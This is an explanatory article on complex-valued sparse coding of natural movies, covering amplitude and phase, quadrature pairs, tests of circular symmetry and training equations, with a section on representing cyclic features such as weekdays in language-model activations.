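# Complex-valued sparse coding of natural movies, and its use for circular features in language models

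## Amplitude and phase in a sparse code

Sparse coding describes data, such as a small piece of a photograph, as a sum of a few patterns from a larger set. This set is called a dictionary, each pattern in it is a dictionary element, and an algorithm learns them from examples. In the original method, each element has one number that sets how much of its pattern goes into the sum. Complex-valued sparse coding instead gives each element a pair of patterns and two numbers, an amplitude and a phase. The amplitude measures how strongly a feature is present, and the phase is an angle that specifies which variant of the feature is present, where the variants form a circle.

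In *Learning Transformational Invariants from Natural Movies* (2009), Cadieu and Olshausen trained a complex-valued code on footage of animals in grassland. An element's phase followed the position of an edge in the image. Language models may pose a related problem, because weekdays and months are also cyclic, but the usual tool for decomposing a model's internal vectors gives each feature a single direction and a single number.

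### Images as sums of a few elements

A grey-scale patch of 16 by 16 pixels is a list of 256 brightness values. Sparse coding writes it as

$$I(x) = \sum_i u_i A_i(x) + n(x)$$

where $x$ is a position in the patch, $I(x)$ is the brightness there, $A_i(x)$ is the $i$-th dictionary element (a pattern the size of the patch), and $u_i$ is its coefficient. The last term, $n(x)$, is noise, meaning whatever the elements leave unexplained. The dictionary stays fixed from patch to patch while the coefficients change, and for any one patch most of them are at or near zero.

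The method goes back to Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, in which they looked for a dictionary suited to natural scenes. They minimised the sum of the mean squared error between the patch and its reconstruction and a penalty for spreading activity over many coefficients. Their formula had no explicit noise term. One penalty they tried is the sum of absolute values. It is 1 for the coefficients (1, 0) but about 1.4 for (0.71, 0.71), a vector of the same length, so it favours putting all the activity on one element. Two other penalties gave similar results.

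Learning alternates between two steps. With the dictionary held fixed, the algorithm finds the coefficients for each patch that minimize the combined error and sparsity penalty. It then adjusts the elements slightly to reduce the error, averaged over many patches. Olshausen and Field started with 192 random elements and trained them on about 400,000 presentations of patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. The vast majority of the elements became small striped patterns, each with its own position, orientation and scale. These patterns resemble Gabor functions, which are waves under a bell-shaped envelope. They also resemble the receptive fields of simple cells, the neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to an edge at a certain place and angle. Principal components analysis, which finds the perpendicular patterns that capture the most variance, instead gave patterns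 spread over the whole patch.

*Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* (Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland, 2009) reports that a dictionary of 100 elements needed about 20 active ones per patch to reach the chosen accuracy. The paper also covers overcomplete dictionaries, which have more elements than the data have independent dimensions. In the largest, with 1,024 elements, the active share could be reduced to 1 per cent with some loss of accuracy. Because elements compete to represent a patch, a round element may overlap a long edge considerably and still get a coefficient of zero when a ridge-like element fits the edge better.

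### What one number per element leaves out

When an edge in a movie lines up with a striped element, that element has a large positive coefficient. After the edge has drifted a quarter of the stripe pattern's period, the coefficient is near zero, and after half a period it is negative. The coefficients of neighbouring elements rise and fall at different times. Only the edge's position has changed, but every coefficient that describes it has changed, and no single coefficient is enough to tell that the same edge was present throughout.

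Olshausen and colleagues trace this to how the elements jointly represent a feature. A feature seldom matches one element exactly. It usually lies between two or more, so the code has to mix them, and activity passes from one to the next as the feature moves. The dictionary also becomes redundant. Grimes and Rao (2002), in *A Bilinear Model for Sparse Coding*, pointed out that sparse coding algorithms learn the same feature again at many locations. Culpepper (2006), in the lecture slides *Factoring movies into 'what' and 'where'*, also criticized this duplication and added that fine-grained elements need the most copies, since a small shift alters them most. He observed that edges in a film appear and then travel, rather than vanishing in one place and reappearing in another.

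Both works proposed keeping features and transformations as separate sets of variables and multiplying them, so that, by Culpepper's count, $M$ features and $N$ transformations would replace $M \times N$ elements. Complex-valued sparse coding makes a more limited version of this split within each element.

### One element, two parts

Cadieu and Olshausen write a film patch as

$$I(x,t) = \sum_i a_i(t)\left[\cos\phi_i(t)\,A_i^R(x) + \sin\phi_i(t)\,A_i^I(x)\right] + n(x,t)$$

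- $I(x,t)$ is the brightness at position $x$ in frame $t$, and $n(x,t)$ is the noise there.
- $A_i^R(x)$ and $A_i^I(x)$ are the two patterns, the real and the imaginary part, that make up the $i$-th complex element. They are ordinary real-valued images, and they do not depend on time.
- $a_i(t)$ is the amplitude, which is never negative.
- $\phi_i(t)$ is the phase, an angle.

The word "complex" comes from a compact way of writing the same thing. Let $A_i = A_i^R + jA_i^I$ with $j=\sqrt{-1}$, and let the coefficient be $z_i = a_i e^{j\phi_i}$, a point in the plane at distance $a_i$ from the origin and at angle $\phi_i$. Multiplying $A_i$ by the conjugate of $z_i$ (the same point with its angle reversed) and keeping only the real part gives the bracketed expression above, so the image is still real-valued.

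If an element has amplitude 2 and phase 60 degrees, the weight on its real part is 2 × cos 60° = 1, and the weight on its imaginary part is 2 × sin 60° ≈ 1.73. In this example, the real part is a bright vertical bar with dark flanks, and the imaginary part is an edge, dark on the left and bright on the right. In the table, the phase goes through a full circle while the amplitude stays constant.

| Phase | Weight on real part | Weight on imaginary part | Pattern in the image |
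|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0 | bright bar in the centre |
| 60° | 1 | 1.73 | bright bar, displaced to the right |
| 90° | 0 | 2 | edge, dark to bright |
| 180° | −2 | 0 | dark bar in the centre |
| 270° | 0 | −2 | edge, bright to dark |
| 360° | 2 | 0 | bright bar in the centre |

For an idealised pair, this follows from a basic trigonometric identity. Let the real part be $g(x)\cos kx$ and the imaginary part $g(x)\sin kx$, where $g(x)$ is the bell-shaped envelope and $k$ sets the spacing of the stripes. The weighted sum is $2\,g(x)\cos(kx-\phi)$. As the phase $\phi$ changes, the envelope stays fixed and the stripes slide beneath it, moving one period for each full turn of phase. If the period is 8 pixels, a phase change of 60 degrees moves them by 1.33 pixels. Stripes fade out at one side of the envelope as new ones enter at the other, so the film looks like a striped cloth drawn steadily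 past a small window.

Phase gives position only within one period of the stripes, and only inside the element's own window. An edge that moves beyond the window must be represented by another element, so complex elements still come in many copies across the patch. The pair removes the flicker inside each window. In a 96-frame sequence that Olshausen and colleagues encoded, the amplitudes were sparse but persisted over time, while the two weights, $a\cos\phi$ and $a\sin\phi$, tended to rise and fall from frame to frame. Motion appeared as a linear increase or decrease in phase while the amplitude was sizeable. When the amplitude is zero, the phase is undefined because a point at the origin has no angle. The sparsity penalty depends only on the amplitude, so changing the phase doesn't affect it.

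### Quadrature pairs

The two parts in this example form a quadrature pair, meaning that they match in position, orientation and frequency but are a quarter cycle apart in phase. The textbook chapter *Filter Banks* gives the exact condition that the second filter must be the Hilbert transform of the first. This operation multiplies the positive frequencies in the first filter's Fourier transform by $-j$ and the negative ones by $j$, which turns a cosine into a sine. Combining the two filters into one complex filter cancels the negative frequencies, so a one-sided spectrum is a convenient sign that a pair is in quadrature.

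Vision scientists used such pairs long before anyone learned them from films. Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, squared the outputs of two filters in quadrature and added them to measure motion energy. Their filters were oriented in time as well as space, but the arithmetic is the same as in the table. One row gives 1² + 1.73² = 4, the amplitude squared, and every other row also gives 4. The sum stays steady because each filter responds strongly where the other responds weakly. If the two parts were identical, changing the phase would only brighten, dim and invert one fixed pattern. If one part were much stronger than the other, the feature would pulse as it moved.

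Real pairs meet the condition approximately. For Gabor filters, it holds only when the envelope is wide enough relative to the wavelength. The parts that Cadieu and Olshausen obtained were roughly in quadrature, although their formula does not require it. This relationship emerged because training favored amplitudes that were sparse and changed slowly.

### Phase without movement

Since the formula only mixes two patterns, changing the phase produces whatever change leads from one pattern to the other. Olshausen and colleagues also note that a phase shift can be any transformation that occurs between features, not only a literal shift in the image.

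Phase can also represent rotation instead of movement. The horizontal slope of a Gaussian blob serves as a detector for vertical edges, and its vertical slope as a detector for horizontal ones. *Filter Banks* shows that cos θ times the first plus sin θ times the second is exactly the same detector rotated by θ. These are the same weights as in the complex element, but here a 60-degree change in phase rotates the detector by 60 degrees without moving it. *Sparse, complex-valued representations of natural sounds* (2013) applies the model to recorded speech instead of images, with elements that are functions of time.

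The same chapter also shows that two parts are not always enough. The second derivative of a Gaussian, a slightly more elaborate stripe detector, needs three fixed filters to cover every angle. A complex element can produce only the patterns in the plane its two parts span. It is also restricted in that the pattern at any phase is the exact negative of the pattern half a turn away, as the table shows. This restriction suits bright and dark bars well, but whether it suits other cyclic features has to be checked case by case.

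### From image patches to language models

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, often with thousands of entries, that successive layers update. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Like the image patch above, it is a list of unlabeled numbers in which researchers hope to find meaningful parts. Many work from the assumption that a feature, such as "this text is in French", corresponds to a direction, so that adding more of that direction to the activation strengthens the feature.

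Superposition is the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A 1,000-dimensional space has at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If the model uses these directions for features, each feature interferes slightly with the others, but the interference stays tolerable as long as few features are present at once. In image-coding terms, the activation is then a sparse sum over an overcomplete dictionary.

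A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network meant to recover this dictionary. Its encoder computes a long list of coefficients from the activation, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions. Each coefficient belongs to one latent, a scalar unit with a single decoder direction. The aim is the same as Olshausen and Field's, to keep both the number of active elements and the error small. They searched for the best coefficients for each patch, whereas an SAE's encoder computes them in one pass. The coefficients of a standard SAE also cannot be negative, so one latent covers only a half-line from the origin, and at least three latents are needed to cover a plane.

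Cyclic features are difficult for that design. Suppose a model's average activations for the seven weekdays lie around a ring in calendar order, as measurements on several models suggest. A complex element could describe the ring, relative to its centre, with two vectors in place of the two image patterns. Its amplitude would measure how strongly a weekday is present, and its phase would indicate which day, with Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday at about 51 and Wednesday at about 103. "Three days later" would be a turn of about 154 degrees. For months the step would be 30 degrees, so January and July would be on opposite sides of the centre. The alternative is to use seven latents for weekdays, or twelve for months, each with its own direction, but the dictionary would not record that they belong together or what order they come in.

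A weekday could be one element with a phase or several separate directions. Reconstruction error alone can't distinguish the two, because seven latents, with only one active at a time, can reproduce seven average activations perfectly. The single element is justified if amplitude and phase vary separately, or if the model computes with the angle. In film, a moving edge passes through the intermediate phases from one frame to the next, which shows that the two parts of its element belong together. Text lacks this cue because it has no frames in which Monday gradually becomes Tuesday.

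## Testing whether a pair of coefficients needs an amplitude and a phase

Any two coefficients can be rewritten as an amplitude and a phase, but this is useful only if they behave as a pair in the data. Olshausen and colleagues expect this in natural images because of two observations, one about the joint distribution of two filter outputs over many images and the other about how coefficients change over time. Both can serve as tests on new data. Below, $u$ and $v$ are the two coefficients, $a=\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ is their amplitude and $\phi$ is their phase.

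### The shape of the joint distribution

We can apply two filters to many image patches and plot their responses, $u$ and $v$, against each other, with one point per patch. If the responses are sparse, most points lie near the origin and a few lie far out. We then check whether the far points lie mostly in certain directions.

Suppose first that $u$ and $v$ are independent and that each has a Laplace distribution of unit scale, the distribution that corresponds to the absolute-value penalty in sparse coding. Their joint density is

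$$p(u,v)=\tfrac14\,e^{-(|u|+|v|)}$$

The density's contours are diamonds with their corners on the axes. At distance 3 from the origin, the exponent is −3 on the axis, at (3, 0), and −4.24 on the diagonal, at (2.12, 2.12). The density on the diagonal is therefore $e^{-1.24}\approx 0.29$ times the density on the axis, so a response of amplitude 3 is more than three times as likely to come from one filter alone as to be shared equally by both.

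The density of a circularly symmetric distribution depends only on the amplitude $a$. One example is $p(u,v)=\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-a}$, which has a sharp peak at the origin and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its contours are circles, so the ratio is 1 at every radius.

The scatter plot for natural images is closer to circular when the two filters form a quadrature pair. Olshausen and colleagues credit this observation to Zetzsche, Krieger and Wegmann (1999). *The Atoms of Vision* argued that modelling early vision with linear filters amounts to using Cartesian coordinates, and that polar coordinates suit natural images better because the images have a radially separable density, meaning a function of the radius times a function of the angle. This condition is weaker than circular symmetry, since the function of the angle may still have peaks. Zetzsche and colleagues also measured how well people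 discriminate between Gabor patches. The results agreed with a polar code, but they are evidence about human vision, while the scatter plot tests the images themselves.

### Dependence without correlation

In a circularly symmetric distribution, the points $(u,v)$ and $(u,-v)$ are equally common, so the products $uv$ average to zero and the coefficients are uncorrelated. They can still be dependent, because a large $u$ implies a large amplitude, which makes a large $v$ of either sign more likely. The table shows the effect for three distributions, with the Gaussian scaled to the same variance as the Laplace.

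| Joint distribution | Diagonal-to-axis density ratio at radius 1 | At radius 3 | At radius 6 | Standard deviation of $v$ when $u=0$ | When $u=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Laplace | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Circular, density $\propto e^{-a}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.56 |
| Independent Gaussian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The Gaussian row is the only case where a circular pair can be independent. Independence requires the density to be a product $f(u)f(v)$, and circular symmetry requires it to be a function of $u^2+v^2$. If both hold, $\log f(u) + \log f(v)$ depends only on $u^2+v^2$. For a continuous density, this requires $\log f(u)$ to be linear in $u^2$, so $f$ is a zero-mean Gaussian. A circular pair that is sparser than a Gaussian must therefore be dependent.

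Rotating the axes can't remove the dependence between two coefficients whose joint density has circular contours, because every rotation leaves that density unchanged. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for a linear transformation that makes its outputs as independent as possible. If a rotation had mixed two independent Laplace signals, ICA could remove the dependence by turning the axes until they lined up with the corners of the diamond-shaped contours.

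Lyu and Simoncelli (2008), in *Reducing statistical dependencies in natural signals using radial Gaussianization*, state the more general result that no linear transformation can split a non-Gaussian source with elliptical contours into independent components. They found that elliptical distributions described the joint responses of band-pass filters to images and sounds better than linear mixtures of independent sources did. Their nonlinear transformation, which rescales the length of each response vector, removed significantly more dependence from pairs and blocks of responses than ICA or principal components analysis did.

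Polar coordinates provide another nonlinear solution. When the distribution is circular, the phase is uniform at every amplitude, so the amplitude and phase are two independent variables, which no choice of straight axes could provide.

### Running the test

The two-point ratio is easy to calculate but unreliable as a test. If the diamond is turned by 22.5 degrees, the chosen axis and diagonal cross it at equivalent places, and the ratio is 1 even though the distribution isn't circular. A better procedure uses all the angles:

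1. Record $u$ and $v$ over many patches, subtract their means, and whiten them, which means transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Without this step an elliptical cloud would fail for a trivial reason.
2. Sort the points into narrow rings by amplitude. Near the origin, a diamond and a circle differ little, so the outer rings matter most.
3. In each ring, average $\cos 4\phi$ and $\sin 4\phi$ over the points, and take the length of the vector that these two averages form. Four equally spaced corners give a large value, whichever way they point.
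4. Repeat with $2\phi$ in place of $4\phi$, to detect two opposite peaks, and with $\phi$ itself, to detect a single peak.

For independent Laplace coefficients, the length in step 3 is about 0.26 at radius 3. For a circular pair it is zero, apart from a sampling error of roughly 0.03 with 1,000 independent points. Overlapping patches from the same photograph aren't independent, so the sampling error is larger for them. *Natural Image Statistics* (Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer, 2009), a textbook on such models, comes with image data and Matlab code that are a starting point for trying this test.

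### A slow envelope and a fast variable

The test over time checks whether a coefficient behaves like a smooth envelope multiplied by a faster-changing signal. In *Activity bubbles and natural image sequences*, Hyvärinen summarizes the framework that he, Hurri and Väyrynen set out in *Bubbles* (2003). A bubble is a brief burst of activity confined to neighbouring filters on a map. It corresponds to a short, possibly moving contour with a certain orientation and frequency. The filter outputs in a bubble may be uncorrelated, but their squares rise together.

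Squares are necessary because ordinary autocorrelation, the correlation of a signal with a delayed copy of itself, can't identify the right filters. If two uncorrelated signals have equal variance and equal autocorrelation, any mixture of them with weights whose squares add to 1 has the same variance and autocorrelation. A search for the most predictable output therefore can't distinguish the original signals from these mixtures.

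A small example shows how to apply the test to a pair. Let an edge cross an element's window during 8 frames of an 80-frame loop, moving a quarter of a period per frame with amplitude 2. In those frames, $u$ takes the values 2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, −2, 0, and $v$ takes the values 0, 2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, −2. Both are zero for the rest of the loop. The correlation between each quantity and its own value one frame later is:

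- 0 for $u$,
- about −0.05 for $u^2$,
- about 0.86 for $u^2+v^2$.

Squaring $u$ alone isn't enough here because the energy alternates between the two coefficients. The partner $v$ also has to peak in different frames from $u$. If both peaked in the same frames, the sum of squares would go 8, 0, 8, 0, and its correlation would again be −0.05.

Olshausen and colleagues used power spectra to confirm that, on real film, the amplitudes of their trained elements varied significantly more slowly than $u$ and $v$. Training had favoured slow amplitudes, so some of this slowness came from the method. Fixed quadrature filters would give a cleaner test because they aren't trained to produce slow amplitudes.

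### Are the phases really uniform?

Circular symmetry requires every phase to be equally common. Laparra, Gutmann and colleagues tested this on filters learned from data in *Complex-valued independent component analysis of natural images* (2011). They applied a complex version of ICA, whose objective depended only on the amplitudes, to the Fourier coefficients of 16 by 16 pixel patches. The filters formed quadrature pairs, much as in independent subspace analysis, an earlier method that groups coefficients. The amplitudes fitted the assumed distribution well, but many of the phase histograms had two peaks.

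Laparra and colleagues described these histograms with

$$p(\phi)=\frac{1}{2\pi I_0(k)}\,e^{k\cos(2(\phi-\mu))}$$

where $\mu$ is the position of one peak, $k$ sets how sharp the peaks are, and $I_0(k)$ is a Bessel function that makes the total probability 1. The factor of 2 inside the cosine puts the other peak half a turn away. At $k=0$ the distribution is uniform. In the bar-and-edge element described earlier, peaks at 0 and 180 degrees would mean that bright and dark bars are common and edges are rarer. With very sharp peaks, the points would lie almost on a line, and one signed coefficient would do nearly all the work of the pair.

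They then built this phase distribution into the learning objective. The new filters were longer and covered more of the patch, so the assumption about phase affects the features as well as the fit. They justify the change by arguing that a uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy on a circle, so any peaks reduce the number of bits needed to encode the phase. The saving depends heavily on $k$. It is only about 0.01 bits per phase when the peaks are 1.5 times as high as the troughs, but about 0.3 bits when they are 7.4 times as high, at $k=1$.

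The extended model also assumes that amplitude and phase are independent, which conflicts with another of its assumptions. Whitening gives $u$ and $v$ equal variance, so $u^2-v^2 = a^2\cos2\phi$ averages to zero. If amplitude and phase were independent, the average of $\cos2\phi$ would also be zero, but peaks at 0 and 180 degrees make it positive. Two-peaked histograms therefore imply either that the whitening was incomplete or that the phase distribution differs between strong and weak responses. Laparra and colleagues list the independence assumption as something to investigate further.

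*Representation of higher-order statistical structures in natural scenes via spatial phase distributions* (MaBouDi, Shimazaki and colleagues, 2016) fitted mixtures of circular distributions to the phases of a range of Gabor-like filter pairs and compared the fits by likelihood. The phases were uniform for some pairs and had two symmetric peaks about 180 degrees apart for others. *Learning Complex Representations from Spatial Phase Statistics of Natural Scenes* (MaBouDi and colleagues, 2017 preprint) put a non-uniform phase distribution into a generative model, again with independent amplitude and phase. On simulated data, where the true sources are known, the model separated mixed complex signals better than models that assume uniform phase, but this result doesn't measure how much the new phase model improves a code for natural scenes. Trained on natural scenes, the model learned pairs of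 similar Gabor-like filters in quadrature.

In contrast, *Modeling Image Structure with Factorized Phase-Coupled Boltzmann Machines* (2010) states that phases in a complex pyramid, a fixed set of paired filters at several scales, are always uniform across a collection of natural images, though it doesn't show the data. There is good reason to expect uniform phases from filters with many stripes. Moving the image by a fraction of a period changes such a filter's phase and barely affects its amplitude, so patches taken from random positions will include every phase equally often. The argument is weaker for a filter with only one or two stripes, because the same movement also changes its amplitude. Differences between the filters may therefore explain some of the disagreement.

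Peaks in the phase distribution don't rule out a complex element. They mean that some variants of the feature are more common than others. For example, if a language-model feature places the seven weekdays on a circle, its phases should cluster around those seven points.

### Whether phase is informative in each image

A circular distribution doesn't show that phase carries useful information about individual images. Replacing the phase of every response with a random angle, while keeping its amplitude, would leave the distribution of a circular pair unchanged. But images rebuilt from the altered coefficients would have bars and edges in the wrong places.

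Structureless noise can pass the test too. If Gaussian noise is multiplied by 1 in 90 per cent of patches and by 5 in the rest, the responses of a whitened quadrature pair are circular and very sparse. Their kurtosis (the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power) is about 16, compared with 6 for a Laplace distribution and 3 for a Gaussian. Yet the phase in each patch describes only that sample of noise. Similarly, a smooth envelope multiplied by a variable that flips sign at random could pass the test over time.

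Evidence that phase matters comes from how phases relate to each other. Laparra and colleagues recall an experiment by Oppenheim and Lim, who exchanged the Fourier amplitudes and phases of two images. Each resulting image looked more like the one that had supplied the phases. The 2010 Boltzmann-machine paper also reports that the difference between two phases often clusters around a preferred value, even though each phase is uniform by itself. It models such a pair as

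$$p(\phi_1,\phi_2)\propto e^{\kappa\cos(\phi_1-\phi_2-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is now the preferred difference and $\kappa$ is the strength of the preference. At $\kappa=2$, the preferred difference is about 55 times as likely as the opposite one. Edges produce such alignments across neighbouring positions and scales, and a test on one pair at a time misses them. Chuang and Olshausen (2025), in *A model of V1 complex cells based on factorizing amplitude and phase*, return to the complex-valued model for this reason. The standard model of complex cells, neurons that respond to an edge whatever its exact position, discards the phase within each cell's receptive field.

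The responses of fixed filters may pass a symmetry test even when a complex dictionary trained on the same kind of data doesn't learn phase-invariant pairs. Lyu and Simoncelli found elliptical joint distributions for sounds as well as images, but Młynarski (2013) reports that complex sparse coding of natural sounds rarely yields phase-invariant features, so he added assumptions about the dictionary that favour them.

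## Training a complex dictionary on natural movies

Each complex dictionary element starts as two unrelated random patterns, which training must turn into a pair that can share one amplitude. Cadieu and Olshausen alternated between updating the coefficients and the dictionary, as in ordinary sparse coding, until the dictionary stopped changing.

### Preparing the films

The footage came from nature documentaries that Hans van Hateren collected. It shows moving animals, camera motion, tracking shots in which the background slides past, and borders where one moving surface covers another.

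Cadieu and Olshausen low-pass filtered and whitened the films in space before training. Olshausen and colleagues explain the same steps for photographs. The low-pass filter removes artifacts at the highest spatial frequencies. Whitening evens out the power spectrum, which in natural images falls roughly as one over the square of the frequency. A stripe pattern eight times finer than another therefore has about 1/64 of its power, so a squared-error objective on raw pixels would depend almost entirely on the coarse patterns. In a 16-by-16-pixel photograph patch, this preprocessing left about 100 independent dimensions out of 256.

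Cadieu and Olshausen did not whiten the movies in time, because the model was meant to learn the temporal structure. Whitening in time would also have strengthened fast changes relative to slow ones, but the training objective relies on amplitudes that persist.

The patches measured 20 by 20 pixels, and the dictionary had 400 complex elements, or 800 real patterns, which is twice the number of pixels. If filtering removed the same share of dimensions as it did for the photographs, about 156 were left, and the dictionary had about five times as many patterns as remaining dimensions.

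### The objective

Let $r(x,t)$ be the residual, meaning the film patch minus the sum of all the elements at their current amplitudes and phases. Training minimises

$$E=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{x,t} r(x,t)^2+\lambda_s\sum_{i,t}a_i(t)+\lambda_t\sum_{i,t}\left[a_i(t)-a_i(t-1)\right]^2$$

- The first term is the squared error, divided by the noise variance $\sigma^2$.
- The second is the sparsity penalty on the amplitudes, with weight $\lambda_s$. It belongs to the family of mixed-norm penalties, which take a length within each group of coefficients and add up the lengths.
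- The third is the smoothness penalty, with weight $\lambda_t$. It charges for the squared change in amplitude from one frame to the next.

No term penalises the phase, so it can turn as fast as the film requires.

This formula covers two published versions. Cadieu and Olshausen include the noise variance $\sigma^2$ but don't weight the smoothness term separately, so $\lambda_t=1$. Olshausen and colleagues leave out the noise variance and give each penalty a weight. Multiplying the first version by $\sigma^2$ doesn't move its minimum, but it puts a factor of $\sigma^2$ on both penalties, including the one on smoothness. Doubling the noise variance therefore doubles the strength of both penalties relative to the squared error.

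The total penalty is lower when two patterns that are often active together share one element. With $\lambda_s=2$, coefficients of 3 and 4 give a penalty of 2 × 5 = 10 in one element but 2 × (3 + 4) = 14 in two separate elements. Coefficients of 5 and 0 give 10 either way. The smoothness term also favors a shared element when activity passes from one pattern to the other. If an edge moves by a quarter of a period and a pair's coefficients go from (4, 0) to (0, 4), the shared amplitude stays at 4 and the smoothness penalty is zero. In separate elements, each amplitude would change by 4, giving a total smoothness penalty of 32 when $\lambda_t=1$.

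Training may produce pairs even without motion. Chuang, Yun and colleagues (2025) report in *A factorization model of V1 complex cells is selectively invariant* that a related model learned roughly quadrature-like pairs from natural images without motion cues. It also learned pairs whose phase described transformations other than a local shift.

### Gradient steps for amplitude and phase

With the dictionary fixed, the algorithm finds amplitudes and phases by gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps in the direction that lowers $E$ fastest. At phase $\phi_i$, the element's current pattern is

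$$P_i(x)=\cos\phi_i\,A_i^R(x)+\sin\phi_i\,A_i^I(x)$$

and its contribution to the reconstruction is $a_iP_i$. Differentiating $P_i$ with respect to the phase gives the pattern a quarter turn ahead:

$$Q_i(x)=\cos\phi_i\,A_i^I(x)-\sin\phi_i\,A_i^R(x)$$

A small increase in amplitude therefore adds some of $P_i$ to the reconstruction, and a small increase in phase adds some of $a_iQ_i$. The chain rule then gives the two downhill directions:

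$$-\frac{\partial E}{\partial a_i(t)}=\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\sum_x r\,P_i-\lambda_s+2\lambda_t\left[a_i(t-1)+a_i(t+1)-2a_i(t)\right]$$

$$-\frac{\partial E}{\partial \phi_i(t)}=\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,a_i(t)\sum_x r\,Q_i$$

The amplitude grows if the residual contains enough of the element's current pattern to outweigh the sparsity penalty. The smoothness term pulls the amplitude towards the average of its values in the previous and next frames. The phase moves forward if the residual resembles the pattern a quarter turn ahead, and backward if it resembles the negative of that pattern.

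Cadieu and Olshausen print the amplitude rule without the factor 2 on the data term, which has the same effect as doubling $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_t$, so a penalty weight copied from one formula to the other needs rescaling. They also write the smoothness term using only the preceding frame. Except at the ends of a clip, however, each amplitude appears in two of the squared differences, so the full derivative also involves the following frame.

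### Working through one patch

In a simple example, the dictionary has one element whose real and imaginary parts are orthonormal, meaning perpendicular and of length 1. The noise variance is 1, $\lambda_s$ is 2, and there is no smoothness term. Multiplying a patch pixel by pixel with the real part and summing gives 3, and doing the same with the imaginary part gives 4. The patch's projection is therefore (3, 4), which has length 5 and an angle of 53.1 degrees.

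Up to a constant for whatever lies outside the element's plane, the cost is

$$E=a^2-10a\cos(\phi-53.1^\circ)+25+2a$$

For any positive amplitude, the best phase is 53.1 degrees. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero then gives $2a-10+2=0$, so the amplitude is 4 and the coefficients are (2.4, 3.2). The penalty shortens the vector by 1 without changing its direction. In general, for an orthonormal pair, the amplitude is the length of the projection minus $\lambda_s\sigma^2/2$, or zero if the projection is shorter than that.

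Ordinary sparse coding applies the same penalty to each coefficient separately, so the cost becomes $(u-3)^2+(v-4)^2+2|u|+2|v|$. Minimizing it shrinks each coefficient by 1, which gives (2, 3) and moves the angle to 56.3 degrees. The shift is larger for projections near an axis. The table shows both solutions for projections of length 5.

| Angle of the projection | Penalty on amplitude: amplitude, phase | Penalty on each coefficient: amplitude, phase |
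|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4, 0° | 4, 0° |
| 10° | 4, 10° | 3.92, 0° |
| 30° | 4, 30° | 3.65, 24.3° |
| 45° | 4, 45° | 3.59, 45° |
| 53.1° | 4, 53.1° | 3.61, 56.3° |
| 80° | 4, 80° | 3.92, 90° |

With separate penalties, any projection within 11.5 degrees of an axis ends up exactly on it. These zones cover about a quarter of the circle. A steadily moving edge would appear to pause four times per period. Between pauses it would appear to speed up, and its amplitude would fall by about 10 per cent. The penalty alone causes this distortion, since the film and the two patterns are the same in both columns.

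Gradient descent reaches the amplitude-penalty solution in many small steps. At a starting amplitude of 1 and phase of 0, the residual projects to (2, 4). The downhill direction is 2 × 2 − 2 = 2 for the amplitude and 2 × 1 × 4 = 8 for the phase. With a step size of 0.02, the first step changes the amplitude to 1.04 and the phase to 0.16 radians, or about 9 degrees.

Amplitude and phase work best with different step sizes. Near the solution, the second derivative of the cost is 2 in the amplitude direction and 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 in the phase direction. A step size of 0.05 or more would make the phase overshoot without settling, while a step size of 0.02 removes only 4 per cent of the remaining amplitude error per step. An optimiser that adapts to the curvature avoids this compromise. When many elements overlap, each responds to what the others leave unexplained, and the algorithm has to adjust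 them all together.

### Updating and rescaling the dictionary

Once it has amplitudes and phases for a clip, the algorithm keeps them fixed and takes one gradient step on the dictionary. Each part's step is the residual multiplied by that part's weight in the reconstruction:

$$\Delta A_i^R(x)\propto\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t r(x,t)\,a_i(t)\cos\phi_i(t)$$

$$\Delta A_i^I(x)\propto\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t r(x,t)\,a_i(t)\sin\phi_i(t)$$

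The algorithm adds to each part some of the residual from the frames in which that part was active. In the worked example, it adds the residual to the real part with weight 2.4 and to the imaginary part with weight 3.2. If the patch contains structure that neither part can represent, both parts become more like that structure, and the imaginary part changes slightly more.

The residual also contains a little of the element's own pattern, because the sparsity penalty reduced the amplitude from 5 to 4. Every update therefore tends to lengthen the patterns. This growth would never stop by itself, since doubling the length of every pattern and halving every amplitude gives the same reconstruction with half the sparsity penalty. Cadieu and Olshausen prevent it by rescaling the elements to unit length after every dictionary update.

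Their description does not specify whether they rescale the two parts separately or together. Rescaling them separately keeps the lengths equal, but the parts can still drift towards the same direction. Rescaling them together also allows one part to shrink while the other grows.

### What the papers leave out

Cadieu and Olshausen trained this first layer alone until it converged, then added a second layer that models patterns of phase change. They don't report the sparsity weight, noise variance, step sizes, clip length or number of updates.

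Cadieu released Matlab code with a 2012 follow-up paper, *Learning Intermediate-Level Representations of Form and Motion from Natural Movies*. The guide that accompanies it fills some of the gaps:

1. Download the film data, an archive called vid075-chunks.
2. Run `run_8.m`, which uses 8 by 8 patches, or `run_20.m`, which uses 20 by 20. Cadieu recommends starting with the smaller one, although its patches are too small to show much structure in the second layer.
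3. The script sets its parameters, estimates a whitening transform and learns the complex elements.
4. It then infers a large batch of first-layer coefficients and uses them to train the second layer.

Cadieu's guide doesn't list the first-layer parameter values, which are stored in the structure `p.firstlayer`. According to the guide, adjusting the step sizes and the number of iterations would probably speed up convergence. The package includes two general-purpose minimisers, minFunc and `minimize.m`. The code stores the learned elements in whitened coordinates, so viewing them as images requires converting them back to pixels.

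The code comes from the later paper, so its settings may differ from those of the original experiment. The 2012 version also learns patterns among the amplitudes. Chuang and Olshausen adapted this version for their recent model of complex cells.

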